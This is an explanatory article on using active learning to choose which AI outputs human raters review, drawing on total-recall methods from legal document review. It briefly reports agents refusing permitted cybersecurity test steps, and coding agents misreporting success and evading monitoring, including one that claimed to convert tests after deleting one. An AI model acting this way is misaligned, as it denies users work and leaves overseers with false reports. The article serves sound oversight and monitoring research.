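# Active learning for choosing which AI outputs human raters review, and whether total recall is the right objective

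## Choosing which AI outputs people label

Active learning is a branch of machine learning that uses the labels collected so far to help choose which examples people label next. It suits problems where examples are plentiful and human judgement is expensive. A deployed language model produces millions of replies, programs and long records of work, but the people who judge whether those outputs are good or safe can read only a small fraction of them. Developers can choose that fraction at random, or with a keyword search, a fixed filter, or a model that they retrain on each new batch of human judgements.

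The *pool* is the set of outputs to choose from, and the *budget* is the fixed number of human labels available. A *rater* is a person who reads and labels outputs. The *ranker* is the model that scores unlabelled outputs to set the order of review. A *safety label* records whether and how an output is unsafe, and a *preference label* records which of two responses is better. Some of the best-tested methods for choosing what people read come from legal and medical document review, where the aim is *total recall*, which means finding nearly every relevant document with reasonable effort. It is less clear that this aim suits AI outputs, because unsafe ones can be very rare and some do far more harm than others.

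### The active learning loop

The ranker needs a few labels before it can score anything usefully. Raters might label a small random batch, or start from a handful of unsafe outputs that users have reported. From there the loop runs in four steps:

1. The ranker scores every unlabelled output in the pool. For safety labels, the score is usually an estimate of the probability that the output is unsafe.
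2. A selection rule turns the scores into a batch for review.
3. Raters read the batch and label it.
4. The developer retrains the ranker on all the labels gathered so far and goes back to step 1, until the budget runs out or some stopping rule ends the search.

Methods differ mostly in how they pick outputs in step 2. Relevance feedback picks the outputs with the highest scores, uncertainty sampling picks those whose scores lie nearest the line between safe and unsafe, and active search picks those that should lead to the most finds over the whole remaining budget. Batch size also matters. With 2,000 labels in total, batches of 10 allow 199 rounds of retraining before the last batch, while batches of 1,000 allow one.

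Retraining is most clearly useful where a fixed filter fails. *Seven Simple Steps for Log Analysis in AI Systems* (Dubois, Zorer et al., 2026), a guide from the UK AI Security Institute and several partner organisations, describes cybersecurity tests on which models had scored unexpectedly low. Reading a few transcripts by hand suggested that some agents had done badly because they declined key steps as too dangerous. A search for "dangerous", "not able" and "sorry" turned up a few more refusals, but it missed some plain ones because the models' wording varied, especially across generations. A ranker retrained on labelled refusals could pick up wordings that the keywords miss.

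But it could do so only after a rater had seen some of them. An unsafe output of a kind that no rater has labelled may get a low score. If raters are always given the highest-scoring outputs, they won't read it, and no label will correct its score. Every selection rule has to balance finding more of the kinds of unsafe output the ranker already scores highly with checking where its scores may be wrong.

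### How little people read

The best public figures on review volumes concern AI agents that companies use in their own research and engineering. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the safety organisation Apollo Research, compiles figures that Anthropic disclosed in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* and its *Risk Report* (2026). Anthropic's automated monitors flag roughly 100,000 transcripts a week as potentially harmful, and people read about 50. The flags amount to one or two in every thousand transcripts, so the total must be some 50 to 100 million a week, of which people read between one in a million and one in two million.

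Pistillo and colleagues infer from OpenAI's March 2026 post *How We Monitor Internal Coding Agents for Misalignment* that the company escalated between 0.001% and 0.01% of its internal coding agents' trajectories for review. (A trajectory is the step-by-step record of what an agent did.) This figure is not strictly comparable with Anthropic's, which covers only Anthropic's most-used internal platform and counts transcripts that people read rather than escalations. Neither figure covers conversations with the public.

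Having people read 50 transcripts a week out of 50 to 100 million might work rather well if those 50 included the worst ones. The quality of oversight therefore depends almost entirely on how the transcripts are chosen. At Anthropic, monitors first flag 100,000, then automated filtering and AI-written summaries narrow these to 50, or one flagged transcript in 2,000. According to Pistillo and colleagues, Anthropic did not extensively evaluate the summarising and human review steps, so outsiders have little basis for judging how good the 50 are.

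In live monitoring, new outputs keep arriving, so the review budget is a rate, such as 50 outputs a week. Pistillo and colleagues imagine an incident that sets off 5,000 flags at once. At 50 a week, reading them all would take 100 weeks. A company could presumably speed up in an emergency, as Pistillo and colleagues concede, but it would still have to decide which of the 5,000 to read on the first day.

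### Prevalence, precision and recall

Three ratios describe how a search is going. Suppose the pool holds *N* outputs, of which *U* are unsafe, and raters have reviewed *n* outputs and found *u* unsafe ones among them. Then:

- prevalence = *U* / *N*, the share of the pool that is unsafe
- precision = *u* / *n*, the share of reviewed outputs that are unsafe
- recall = *u* / *U*, the share of all the unsafe outputs that the review has found

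The raters' labels are enough to calculate precision. Prevalence and recall depend on *U*, which is unknown in a real pool, so they have to be estimated.

Suppose a pool of 1,000,000 outputs contains 200 unsafe ones (a prevalence of 0.02%), and the budget is 2,000 labels. The budget covers 0.2% of the pool. Based on the figures above, that is at least 20 times the share that OpenAI escalates and at least 2,000 times the share that people read at Anthropic.

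A random sample of 2,000 outputs contains 0.4 unsafe ones on average. The probability that it contains none is about (1 − 0.0002)^2000, or 67%. For a 95% chance of finding at least one unsafe output, raters would need to label about 15,000 randomly chosen outputs.

Now suppose a ranker chooses the 2,000 outputs to label, and unsafe outputs are 50 times as common among them as in the whole pool. Precision rises from 0.02% to 1%, so raters find 20 unsafe outputs, and the other 1,980 labels go to safe ones. Recall is still only 10%, because 180 unsafe outputs remain unread in the pool.

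The arithmetic generalises. Combining the three definitions gives

recall = (precision / prevalence) × (*n* / *N*)

The left bracket is the *enrichment*, which is the rate of unsafe outputs among reviewed items divided by their rate in the pool. The right bracket is the share of the pool that people review. In the example, recall is 50 × 0.002 = 0.1. To find all 200 unsafe outputs with 2,000 labels, the ranker would need an enrichment of 500. A larger budget raises recall in proportion only while enrichment stays constant, and enrichment tends to fall once raters have reviewed the obvious cases.

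An enrichment of 50 looks attainable with current systems, at least for misuse that a language model can recognise. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes a method in use at Anthropic. After each response, the system adds a short instruction asking the same model to assess the safety of the conversation. The model's answer covers whether the request may be harmful, the type of harm, whether the model refused, and the priority for human review, with a one-sentence explanation. This takes little extra computation because the computations for the conversation are still in memory. With Claude Fable 5, self-assessment at a 1% false-positive rate flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier flagged as potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones.

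If those rates held in the million-output pool, the method would flag 156 of the 200 unsafe outputs and 1% of the 999,800 safe ones, or 9,998. The total would be about 10,150 flagged outputs, five times what the budget can cover. Only 1.5% of them would be unsafe, because unsafe outputs are so rare that even a 1% false-positive rate flags far more safe outputs than unsafe ones. Raters who read 2,000 of the flagged outputs at random would still find about 31 unsafe ones, an enrichment of 77 and a recall of 15%. Reading the flagged outputs in order of priority score should do better.

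The 78% is a rough guide because it measures agreement with another classifier and excludes unsafe outputs that both systems miss. If there are many of these, recall is lower when measured against the judgments of careful human raters.

### Three uses for a label

The best outputs to label depend on what the labels are for. People want labels for at least three purposes: to find unsafe outputs and act on them, to train a model, and to measure how common a failure is.

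When people label outputs in order to act on them, a label is useful if the output turns out to be unsafe and someone can still do something about it, such as closing an account or stopping an agent. Pistillo and colleagues describe an incident that OpenAI disclosed, in which monitoring flagged an agent's behaviour within 15 minutes, a person began reviewing it three minutes later, and the company stopped the run 2.5 hours later. For this purpose, it is natural to choose the outputs most likely to be unsafe, with some weight for how bad and how urgent the harm would be. Labelling safe outputs is mostly wasted effort. Near-copies can still be worth reading, since the same harmful request from ten accounts may require ten separate decisions.

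When labels will be used to train a model, the best outputs to label differ from those raters would review to find every unsafe output. A label is useful for training only to the extent that it improves the model, and the hundredth near-copy of a blatant case hardly does. Labelling an output that a safety classifier scores as 50% likely to be unsafe may improve the classifier more than labelling one it scores at 99%, even if the first turns out to be harmless. Classifiers also need harmless examples, especially ones that resemble harmful ones, or they will flag too much. Developers train a *reward model* on preference labels so that it can score responses. They therefore choose pairs of responses for raters to compare, and safety may not be relevant to the comparison. If one response is plainly better and the reward model already scores it higher, a rater's agreement adds little.

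To estimate how common a failure is, researchers should sample outputs at random, with known probabilities. A ranker's selection overestimates the rate because it favors outputs likely to be failures. Of the 2,000 outputs the ranker chose above, 20 are unsafe, or 1%, which is 50 times the rate in the pool. A better ranker would make the overestimate larger.

Random sampling works well for measuring common failures but poorly for rare ones. In *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, a study from the research organisation Transluce, Zhang (2026) examined 8,600 real sessions with coding agents. About 2% contained severe misrepresentation of success, and about 2% contained severe evasion of monitoring. In one session, an agent reported that it had converted a set of tests when it had deleted one that it failed to convert. The sessions came from one public dataset and Transluce's own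 traffic, so the rates may not hold for coding agents in general. If a failure occurs in 2% of sessions, a random sample of 2,000 would contain about 40 cases, enough to place the rate between roughly 1.4% and 2.6%. A sample of that size would most likely contain no cases of a failure that occurs in 0.02% of sessions.

In practice, people often mix these purposes without saying so. Dubois and colleagues, who at that stage want to get to know the data, note that reading every transcript is impractical and suggest sampling either at random or strategically. Their strategic options include extreme scores, cases that barely passed or failed, and rare categories that matter. If mental health crises make up 5% of conversations, for example, they suggest sampling them at a higher rate. This is sensible advice for understanding a system, but the resulting sample will contain too many crises to show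 directly how common they are. The analyst can correct for that only if the sampling rates were recorded.

Some labels serve two purposes. When a rater finds an unsafe output to act on, it is also a training example, and Zhang and colleagues report that self-assessment has exposed large-scale misuse that other methods missed and has helped improve Anthropic's other classifiers. Finding and measuring unsafe outputs are harder to combine. If raters in the million-output pool set aside 500 of their 2,000 labels for a random sample, they give up about five of the 20 unsafe outputs they would have found, or somewhat fewer if the ranker had put its best candidates first. The random sample has only about a one in ten chance of containing any unsafe output.

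## The total recall objective in document review

Most people who search want a few good results and stop once they have them. Salton (1986), in *Another Look at Automatic Text-Retrieval Systems*, says most users choose a short list over a more complete one, and shows why with figures from an evaluation of Medlars, the biomedical search service of the US National Library of Medicine. Narrow searches returned 40 to 50 references and found 19% of the relevant ones. Finding 58% meant looking through 175 references, and finding 89% meant looking through 500 to 600, of which only about 135 were relevant.

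*Autonomy and Reliability of Continuous Active Learning for Technology-Assisted Review* (Cormack and Grossman, 2015) names three groups of searchers who need nearly every relevant document. Lawyers are the best known. In a lawsuit, each side can demand the other's documents on a given subject, and the side that holds the documents does the searching, so it may have little incentive to search well. Medical researchers who write systematic reviews pool the results of all the studies on a question, and their statistics are valid only if the set of studies is reasonably complete and not skewed by anyone's preferences. Builders of search test collections need to know which documents are relevant to a query so that they can score search engines. If they miss a relevant document, an engine may lose marks for finding it.

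All three groups need a tool that performs well on each search, not just on average. If a lawyer's search fails, the tool's good performance in other people's cases doesn't help that lawyer.

### Searchers who thought they had 75%

People who need to find nearly every relevant document can be badly wrong about whether they have done so. Blair and Maron (1985), in *An Evaluation of Retrieval Effectiveness for a Full-Text Document-Retrieval System*, tested STAIRS, an IBM program that found documents containing chosen combinations of words. The collection held just under 40,000 documents, or about 350,000 pages, from the defence of a $237 million lawsuit over the building of San Francisco's BART rail system. The defence lawyers said they needed at least 75% of the documents relevant to each request. Blair (1996) later recalled in *STAIRS Redux* that they also wanted every "vital" document.

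Two lawyers wrote 51 requests for information. Paralegals who knew the case turned each request into word searches and sent the lawyer paper copies of what they found. The lawyer graded every document as vital, satisfactory, marginally relevant or irrelevant, and could ask the paralegals to search again as often as necessary. A search ended only when the lawyer stated in writing that he or she was satisfied, meaning that the lawyer believed the search had found more than 75% of the relevant documents.

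Blair and Maron then measured recall for 40 of the requests, keeping the other 11 to check their sampling and the lawyers' grading. Measuring recall was hard because they had to estimate how many relevant documents nobody had found. A typical request had 100 to 200 relevant documents, or 0.25% to 0.5% of the collection, and a random sample of the whole collection turned up no missed ones. So they sampled documents that partly matched a search. For example, if a paralegal had searched for documents containing all of four terms, there were 14 groups of documents that contained at least one of the terms but not all four. They sampled from groups like these, sometimes after adding synonyms to the terms, and the lawyers graded the samples without knowing that they came from outside their own results.

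On average, the searches found 20% of the relevant documents. Recall ranged from 2.8% to 78.7%, and only one of the 40 searches exceeded 75%. The true average was probably lower, because the estimate leaves out any relevant documents outside the near misses.

The searches missed documents mainly because people used different words for the same thing. The lawyers wanted everything about an accident, so the paralegals searched for "accident" and relevant names. But people who might have been to blame tended to write about an "unfortunate situation" or a "difficulty", and the minutes of one meeting opened with a remark that everyone knew why they were there. For another request, Blair and Maron searched for more than 40 hours, found a single piece of equipment under five different names, and stopped only because they ran out of time. Keyword searches for refusals by AI agents miss cases for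 much the same reason.

The lawyers didn't notice because the results looked good. About 79% of the documents they received were relevant, and they never saw the relevant ones that the searches missed. Blair calls this mistake the "fallacy of abundance", a term he takes from the information scientist Don Swanson, because finding plenty on a subject creates the impression that little remains hidden. When the lawyers ran five of the searches themselves, their average recall was 15%, against 11% for the paralegals, a difference that could easily have been chance.

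Salton objected to the study's wider conclusions. He pointed out that Medlars also achieved about 20% recall at 75% precision on narrow searches, even though experts had indexed its whole collection by hand, so the result was no argument for going back to manual indexing. That objection seems fair, but Salton agreed that these lawyers needed higher recall, and he didn't dispute the finding that matters here, which is that the lawyers believed their search had 75% recall when an independent check found 20%.

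### Recall as a function of effort

To compare ways of searching, researchers treat recall as something that grows as the review goes on. Suppose a collection of *N* documents contains *R* relevant ones, and reviewers read the documents in some order. Let *y*ᵢ be 1 if the *i*-th document they read is relevant and 0 if it is not. After *n* documents,

recall(*n*) = (*y*₁ + *y*₂ + … + *y*ₙ) / *R*

The total recall objective is to order the documents so that recall(*n*) gets close to 1 at the smallest possible *n*. A *gain curve* plots recall(*n*) against *n*. If every relevant document came first, the curve would climb in a straight line to 1 at *n* = *R* and then stay flat. In random order, it would climb, on average, in a straight line to 1 at *n* = *N*, the end of the collection. The curves of real methods fall between these two, and they usually start steep and flatten as relevant documents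 become scarce.

One way to summarize the curve as a single number is to fix a recall level and measure the effort needed to reach it. Cormack and Grossman use *75% recall effort*, the number of documents that people must review to reach a recall of 0.75. This includes documents reviewed only to train the ranker, so a method's training effort counts against it. They tested their continuous active learning method, which keeps sending reviewers the documents it scores highest, on four mock legal requests in a collection of several hundred thousand emails and attachments. Its 75% recall effort was 6,000 documents for two requests and 11,000 for the other two.

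The other way is to fix the effort and measure the recall. But reviewing 1,000 documents may be plenty when 50 are relevant and is far too few when 5,000 are, so researchers often scale the number reviewed to *R*, the number of relevant documents in the collection. The measure *recall @ aR + b* is the recall reached after reviewing *a* documents for every relevant one, plus a fixed *b* more. With 100 relevant documents, *a* = 2 and *b* = 100, reviewers would read 300. At *a* = 1 and *b* = 0, recall and precision are equal, because the number of documents read equals the number of relevant ones.

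### The TREC Total Recall Track

The largest public comparison of high-recall methods took place in 2015 and 2016 at the Text Retrieval Conference (TREC), an annual research evaluation co-sponsored by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). *TREC 2016 Total Recall Track Overview* (Grossman, Cormack and Roegiest, 2017) describes the procedure. Each team's system downloaded a collection of documents and a short topic, such as "Billboards" or "Felon disenfranchisement", and submitted documents to a web server that stood in for the human reviewer. The server immediately replied whether each document was relevant, based on judgements people had made in advance, and the system could use the answer to choose what to submit next. Effort was measured by the number of documents submitted. In 2016 each team also had to declare the point at which it would have stopped.

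The main 2016 collection was 290,099 emails from Jeb Bush's time as governor of Florida, with 34 topics. Fully automatic systems also ran on 2.1 million emails from two Illinois governors' administrations and on 800,000 tweets. During these runs, the systems had no connection to the internet or to their developers.

The organisers gave every team a baseline to beat, an automatic version of continuous active learning whose only human input was the topic and the relevance judgements. In 2016, two commercial teams entered runs in which people wrote searches and read documents alongside the software. The table gives average recall on the Bush emails, where *R* is again the number of relevant documents for the topic.

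| Entry | After *R* documents | After 2*R* | After 4*R* | After 4*R* + 1,000 | At the team's stopping point |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic baseline | 68% | 86% | 93% | 97% | 94.5% |
| eDiscoveryTeam (human-assisted) | 67% | 79% | 84% | 87% | 73.6% |
| catres (human-assisted) | 51% | 72% | 83% | 87% | 73.5% |

The last column exaggerates the difference between the methods because it reflects both how well a team searched and how soon it chose to stop. The gap is smaller at equal effort, and the baseline and the eDiscoveryTeam performed almost equally over the first *R* documents. The baseline did better at finding the last third of the relevant documents. One academic entry did very slightly better than the baseline on the Bush emails, but not on the other two collections, and it took more than ten times as long to run. Grossman and colleagues conclude that no entry in either year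 consistently achieved higher recall with less effort than the baseline.

In NIST's *Proceedings* (2015), one academic team called the baseline "extremely strong" and reported that none of its changes reliably improved on it. But the three lawyers of the e-Discovery Team wrote that their mix of manual and automatic searching had found relevant documents faster and more precisely than the automatic methods on all 30 of their topics. They also reported the highest F1 scores at the point where they stopped. F1 combines precision and recall, so a team can score well by stopping early, while the results are still mostly relevant. This may explain part of the disagreement.

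The organisers' account also calls for caution, because Cormack and Grossman built the baseline, helped to run the track, and advocate the method behind it. People had judged the Bush and Illinois emails after a selection process that used machine learning, which might favour similar systems. But the baseline did about as well on the tweets, which other people had labelled independently. If anything, the effort figures understate the human-assisted teams' work, since the server didn't count documents that some participants read but didn't submit. The baseline's lead at high recall appears to be real, though its lead over the better human-assisted team at low effort looks negligible.

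Advocates of manual searching suspected that automatic systems reach high recall by collecting easy documents while missing important or unusual ones. So the organisers asked the people judging the Bush emails to mark "key" documents and sort the relevant ones into subtopic folders, 348 in all. At its stopping point, the baseline's recall was about 97% for key documents, slightly higher than for all relevant documents. Its average recall across the subtopics was about the same as its overall recall.

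Recall fell much further when other assessors decided what was relevant. Three more assessors each judged a sample of 50 documents per topic. When the baseline stopped, its recall was 88% measured against the majority's judgement and 70% to 73% measured against any single assessor's. Much of that drop is probably due to the assessors rather than the search. If 30% of the documents an assessor calls relevant are mistakes, even a perfect search scores only 70% against that assessor. Grossman and Cormack (2018), in *Technology-Assisted Review in Electronic Discovery*, therefore call recall figures "essentially meaningless" unless one knows how they were estimated. They regard 65% recall at 65% precision as close to the best anyone can achieve when measured against an independent reviewer.

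### Proportionality

Courts don't require perfect recall. In US federal cases, Rule 26 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure limits discovery to what is proportional to the needs of the case. A judge considers, among other things, how important the issues are, how much money is in dispute, what resources the parties have, and whether the burden or expense of the search outweighs its likely benefit. A party may stop once further searching would be disproportionate, even if some relevant documents haven't been found.

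The table above shows how the burden grows. Of the first *R* documents that the baseline submitted, 68% were relevant, compared with 18% of the next *R* and 3.5% of the 2*R* after that. At an illustrative $2 per document read, each relevant document costs about $3 to find in the first stretch, $11 in the second and $57 in the third. A company defending a $237 million lawsuit would readily pay $57, but someone suing over a few thousand dollars might reasonably refuse. More generally, if reading a document costs *c* and finding another relevant one is worth *v*, continuing is worthwhile as long as the chance that the next document is relevant exceeds *c*/*v*.

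So proportionality does not set a recall level that is right for every case, and a respectable recall estimate does not make it acceptable to leave relevant documents out. Grossman and Cormack warn that the difficulty of measuring recall does not justify deliberately excluding 35% of the relevant documents, and that the aim is still to find them all "as nearly as practicable". In the 2016 track, teams had to make this judgement themselves by declaring when further effort would be disproportionate. In a real review, where no server holds the answers, reviewers have to estimate when they have reached that point.

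### A recall target or a fixed budget

A lawyer with a recall target and an AI developer with a fixed number of labels face different problems:

- With a recall target, the searcher picks a level such as 75% and tries to minimise the number of documents read. Effort is open.
- With a fixed budget, the searcher can afford *B* labels and tries to maximise what they find. Recall is open.

Both can use the same gain curve, but they depend on different parts of it and may favor different methods. On the key documents in the Bush emails, the eDiscoveryTeam reached 77% recall after *R* submissions, against 74% for the baseline. After 2*R*, the baseline led by 89% to 86%. These differences are small, and the human-assisted figure may not count all the reading people did, but they show how the better method can depend on when the budget runs out.

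A fixed budget also limits recall. If a pool contains 20,000 unsafe outputs and raters can label 2,000, recall cannot exceed 10%, even if every output they read is unsafe. Someone with a recall target would then ask for more reviewers.

### What the objective assumes

The total recall objective, in the form that document review uses, rests on five assumptions:

- The pool is fixed and complete. Every document exists before the review starts, and everything worth finding is in the collection. Lawyers often narrow a collection by date, keyword or custodian (the person whose files they are) before review. If that step keeps 80% of the relevant documents and the review finds 90% of those, recall for the whole process is 72%.
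- Relevance is a yes-or-no matter. Blair and Maron's lawyers used four grades, but for calculating recall the top three all counted as relevant.
- Every relevant document is worth the same. Each one adds 1/*R* to recall, whether it decides the case or repeats a memo that the reviewers have already read.
- The review is the end product. Its purpose is to find the relevant documents and have people read them, and the ranker has done its job once they have.
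- Effort may grow with the number of relevant documents. An allowance of 2*R* + 100 comes to 300 documents when 100 are relevant, and to 20,100 when 10,000 are.

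## Relevance feedback, which reviews the likeliest cases first

Relevance feedback always gives reviewers the highest-scoring unread documents. *Continuous active learning* (CAL) repeats this until reviewers have found enough relevant documents. In the TREC Total Recall Track, no team consistently beat the baseline, which used relevance feedback.

CAL would direct raters to the AI outputs most likely to need action. But the search can fail to get started, or keep returning outputs similar to those already found.

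### How Auto TAR works

In 2015, Cormack and Grossman published a version of CAL called Auto TAR, short for autonomous technology-assisted review. The TREC baseline is an implementation of it. Nobody has to tune it to the collection or the topic. With AI outputs in place of documents, it runs as follows:

1. Put one unsafe example, the *seed*, in the training set.
2. Set the batch size *B* to 1.
3. Add 100 random outputs from the pool to the training set, provisionally labelled "safe".
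4. Train the ranker, then take the 100 random outputs out again.
5. Score every output that raters haven't read, and send them the top *B*.
6. Add the raters' labels to the training set.
7. Increase *B* by a tenth, rounded up.
8. Go back to step 3 and draw a new random 100. Continue until raters have found enough unsafe outputs.

The seed guarantees that the ranker has at least one example of what people are looking for. Cormack and Grossman's earlier version of CAL began with a batch of 1,000 documents, which could contain no relevant ones.

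The ranker also needs examples of safe outputs. A random draw of 100 outputs, provisionally labeled safe, will usually do, because nearly everything in the pool is safe. At a prevalence of 0.02%, there is a 98% chance that all 100 are safe, so having raters check them would waste their time. If unsafe outputs are common, a few of the provisional labels will be wrong, but even a mediocre ranker should then find some unsafe outputs. A new 100 are drawn each round, so an unlucky draw affects only that round's training. Cormack and Grossman suspect that changing the draw also helps the search reach different aspects of a topic. When they tried 1,000 random documents instead of 100, the results seemed to get worse.

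Relevance feedback sends raters the outputs scored most likely to be unsafe because it aims to find unsafe outputs, whereas uncertainty sampling aims to train the best possible classifier. In continuous active learning (CAL), each ranker only has to choose the next batch before a newly trained one replaces it.

Growing batches balance frequent retraining against computing time. Retraining after every label would give the ranker the most chances to learn, but the system would have to rescore the whole pool each time. If people reviewed the whole pool, the total computation would grow with the square of the pool's size. Large batches from the start would use hundreds of labels on cases chosen by a ranker trained with only one unsafe example. Under Auto TAR's rule, batch sizes go up by one until they reach 11, then continue 13, 15, 17 and so on. The first ten rounds use only 55 labels, and a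 budget of 2,000 labels lasts into the 38th round.

The compromise is unnecessary when enough computing power is available. In *Comparing GenAI to Machine Learning and Manual Review for eDiscovery*, Cormack and Grossman (2026) ran CAL on 45,004 documents and retrained the model after every label.

The ranker can be quite simple. The version that Zhang, Cormack and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating Sentence-Level Relevance Feedback for High-Recall Information Retrieval*, describe applies logistic regression, a standard method for predicting yes-or-no outcomes, to weighted word counts. A word that appears *tf* times in a document gets the weight

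(1 + log *tf*) × log(*N* / *df*)

where *N* is the number of documents and *df* is the number that contain the word. Rare words therefore count for more than common ones. ASReview, a widely used program for screening papers for systematic reviews, runs a similar loop by default with a different simple classifier, as *TiAb Review Plugin* (2026) explains.

### Two rounds on a small pool

Suppose a pool holds eight replies from a chatbot, and the developer wants to find the ones that help with fraud. The seed is the line "an email that tricks someone into giving away a password" from the developer's policy.

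To keep the arithmetic short, this ranker uses only four words (email, password, bank and card), and the system draws two random replies per round instead of 100. A word's weight is the share of unsafe training examples that contain it, minus the share of safe training examples that do. A reply's score is the sum of the weights of its words.

| Reply | Counted words | Actually | Score in round 1 | Score in round 2 |
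|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fake bank email asking for a password | email, password, bank | unsafe | 1.5 | already labelled |
| Guide to resetting a forgotten password | password | safe | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Email inviting colleagues to lunch | email | safe | 0.5 | 0 |
| Email thanking a customer | email | safe | 0.5 | 0 |
| Phone script posing as a bank to get a card number | bank, card | unsafe | 0 | 0.5 |
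| Fake parcel notice asking for a card number | card | unsafe | 0 | 0 |
| Letter from a pretend grandson who needs cash | none | unsafe | 0 | 0 |
| Pasta recipe | none | safe | 0 | 0 |

In round 1, the only unsafe example is the seed, and the two randomly drawn safe examples are the lunch invitation and the recipe. "Password" is in the seed and in neither safe example, so its weight is 1. "Email" is in the seed and in one of the two safe examples, so its weight is 0.5. The fake bank email scores highest, at 1.5, and the rater labels it unsafe.

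In round 2, *B* is 2, and the unsafe examples are the seed and the fake bank email. This time the system draws the two harmless emails. "Email" now appears in every example, safe or unsafe, so its weight falls to 0. "Bank" appears in one of the two unsafe examples and gets a weight of 0.5. The rater reviews the top two replies and labels the password guide safe and the phone script unsafe.

After three labels, the rater has found two of the four unsafe replies. The phone script shares no counted word with the seed, so it scored 0 in round 1. The ranker reached it only because a rater had labelled a fraud that mentioned a bank. In round 3, "card" should raise the parcel notice's score in the same way. But the grandson letter shares no counted word with the other frauds, so it will keep scoring the same as the pasta recipe.

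### The 2014 comparison

The best-known evidence for CAL comes from Cormack and Grossman's *Evaluation of Machine-Learning Protocols for Technology-Assisted Review in Electronic Discovery* (2014), which used eight review tasks. Four were mock legal requests from TREC's 2009 Legal Track, including one for everything about fantasy football, on a collection of 723,537 documents. The other four came from real legal matters, with collections of between 294,000 and 1.1 million documents. Depending on the task, between 0.25% and 3.92% of the documents were relevant.

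A simulated reviewer supplied the labels, using answers from earlier human reviews, including their mistakes. Cormack and Grossman measured recall against a separate, more careful set of judgements. In Matter A, only 31% of the documents that the simulated reviewer called relevant really were.

They compared three protocols, using the same classifier, the same text features and batches of 1,000:

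- CAL began with 1,000 documents drawn at random from the results of a keyword search. In every later round, the reviewer labelled the 1,000 highest-scoring documents.
- Uncertainty sampling began with the same 1,000, and the reviewer then labelled the documents that the ranker was least sure about. Once training ended, the reviewer read the remaining documents in order of score.
- Random training used random documents throughout, and the reviewer again read the rest in order of score once training ended.

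For the last two, someone has to decide when to stop training. Cormack and Grossman tried every training-set size and kept the best, which gave both methods the benefit of hindsight. The table shows the effort needed to reach 75% recall, in thousands of documents. It also includes a variant of CAL that began with 1,000 random documents instead of keyword results.

| Matter | Prevalence | CAL | Uncertainty sampling, best stopping point | Random training, best stopping point | CAL with a random seed set |
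|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 201 | 0.34% | 6 | 7 | 56 | 6 |
| 202 | 1.31% | 11 | 12 | 26 | 12 |
| 203 | 0.25% | 6 | 6 | 99 | 637 |
| 207 | 1.22% | 11 | 13 | 35 | 12 |
| A | 0.36% | 11 | 12 | 85 | 15 |
| B | 1.52% | 8 | 10 | 20 | 10 |
| C | 0.48% | 4 | 5 | 7 | 4 |
| D | 3.92% | 18 | 18 | 37 | 19 |

CAL needed 4,000 to 18,000 documents, and random training needed 7,000 to 99,000. The gap was generally widest where relevant documents were rarest. In Matter 203, CAL found roughly 1,370 relevant documents among the first 6,000, an enrichment of about 90. Someone reading in random order would have needed to read about 540,000 documents to find as many.

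CAL's lead over uncertainty sampling is much smaller. Uncertainty sampling needed 5,000 to 18,000 documents, tying with CAL on two tasks and losing by one or two batches on the other six. But it did so well only because Cormack and Grossman chose when to stop training in hindsight. When training always stopped after 2,000 documents, uncertainty sampling needed 5,000 to 237,000 documents. When it always stopped after 8,000, it needed 10,000 to 53,000. Reviewers can't know the best stopping point in advance, and CAL doesn't require them to choose one.

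Auto TAR did a little better still. When Cormack and Grossman gave the 2014 version of CAL the same word features as Auto TAR, it needed 3,400 to 9,400 documents, depending on the TREC task, and Auto TAR needed 500 to 1,400 fewer on each of the four tasks. Auto TAR also equalled or beat the older version at almost every recall level on 103 subjects in a collection of about 800,000 Reuters news stories.

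This is good evidence for CAL in legal review. It is less certain that the result applies to unsafe outputs, because the lowest prevalence in the comparison, 0.25%, is more than ten times the 0.02% in the earlier example of a million outputs. The simulated reviewer also always gave the same answer for a given document, whereas a real person's standards may drift.

These effort figures count every document equally, but a long agent transcript takes far more reading than a short reply. Zhang, Cormack and colleagues simulated a review in which people saw only the highest-scoring sentence of each document, and recall for a given number of labels barely fell. They also describe a trial in which 50 participants found significantly more relevant documents in an hour when the system showed them a single paragraph from each document. Excerpts could also let raters review more AI outputs on the same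 budget. They would work less well when an agent's individual steps look harmless but its overall plan is harmful.

### The cold start

The table's last column shows that CAL can fail badly with a random seed set. Effort rose by at most 4,000 documents on seven tasks, but in Matter 203 it rose from 6,000 to 637,000, which is 88% of the collection. Reading in random order would have been quicker.

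The 1,000 random documents in that seed set included only two relevant ones. The original seed set came from a crude keyword search for phrases such as "forecast", "earnings" and "balance sheet". Only 3.4% of the search results were relevant, but at that rate a seed set of 1,000 would contain about 34 relevant documents, which was plenty.

Auto TAR starts with only one example rather than two, yet it reached 75% recall on the same task after 3,800 to 4,300 documents. Cormack and Grossman suspect that the older version's classifier overfitted, meaning it learned accidental patterns in a training set with hardly any relevant documents. Auto TAR's different text features may also have helped.

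The ranker needs examples of unsafe outputs before it can find more, but raters need the ranker's help to find those examples. Researchers call this problem the *cold start*. Grossman and Cormack point out that if one item in *N* is relevant, people have to read *N* random items on average to find the first. At a prevalence of 0.02%, that is 5,000 labels, two and a half times the 2,000-label budget.

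The study closest to the AI case is about harmful web pages. For *Toward optimal allocation of human resources for active learning*, Attenberg and Provost (2009) worked with AdSafe Media, a company that helped advertisers avoid pages with hate speech, pornography and similar content. They put the prevalence of such categories at between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 10 million, and report that active learning finds no examples of the rarest ones. They propose having people look for examples with a search engine.

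Attenberg and Provost tested this on six collections with about 20 to 200 ordinary items for each item of the class sought. They simulated people searching for examples by training classifiers on equal numbers of both classes. These classifiers improved much faster than those trained on examples chosen by either of two active learning methods.

The test overstates how well searching works, because its examples were drawn at random from the whole rare class, while real searchers tend to find the obvious cases. It also provides little evidence about relevance feedback once it is under way, because both active learning methods favoured examples on which the classifier was unsure or a committee of classifiers disagreed. But the broader conclusion seems right, because when a class is very rare, the first problem is to find any examples, and people with a search engine can do that better than an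 untrained ranker. The company found that a mixture of searching and active learning worked best in its live system.

Auto TAR's seed solves most of the cold-start problem, but on a few of the 100 topics that Cormack and Grossman took from two other TREC collections, Auto TAR found almost nothing beyond the seed. They argue that such failures are easy to spot and that the user can start again with another seed.

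That is less reassuring for unsafe outputs. Lawyers usually have good reason to think relevant documents exist. A developer who seeds a search with an imagined failure and finds nothing can't easily tell whether the search failed or the model never behaves that way.
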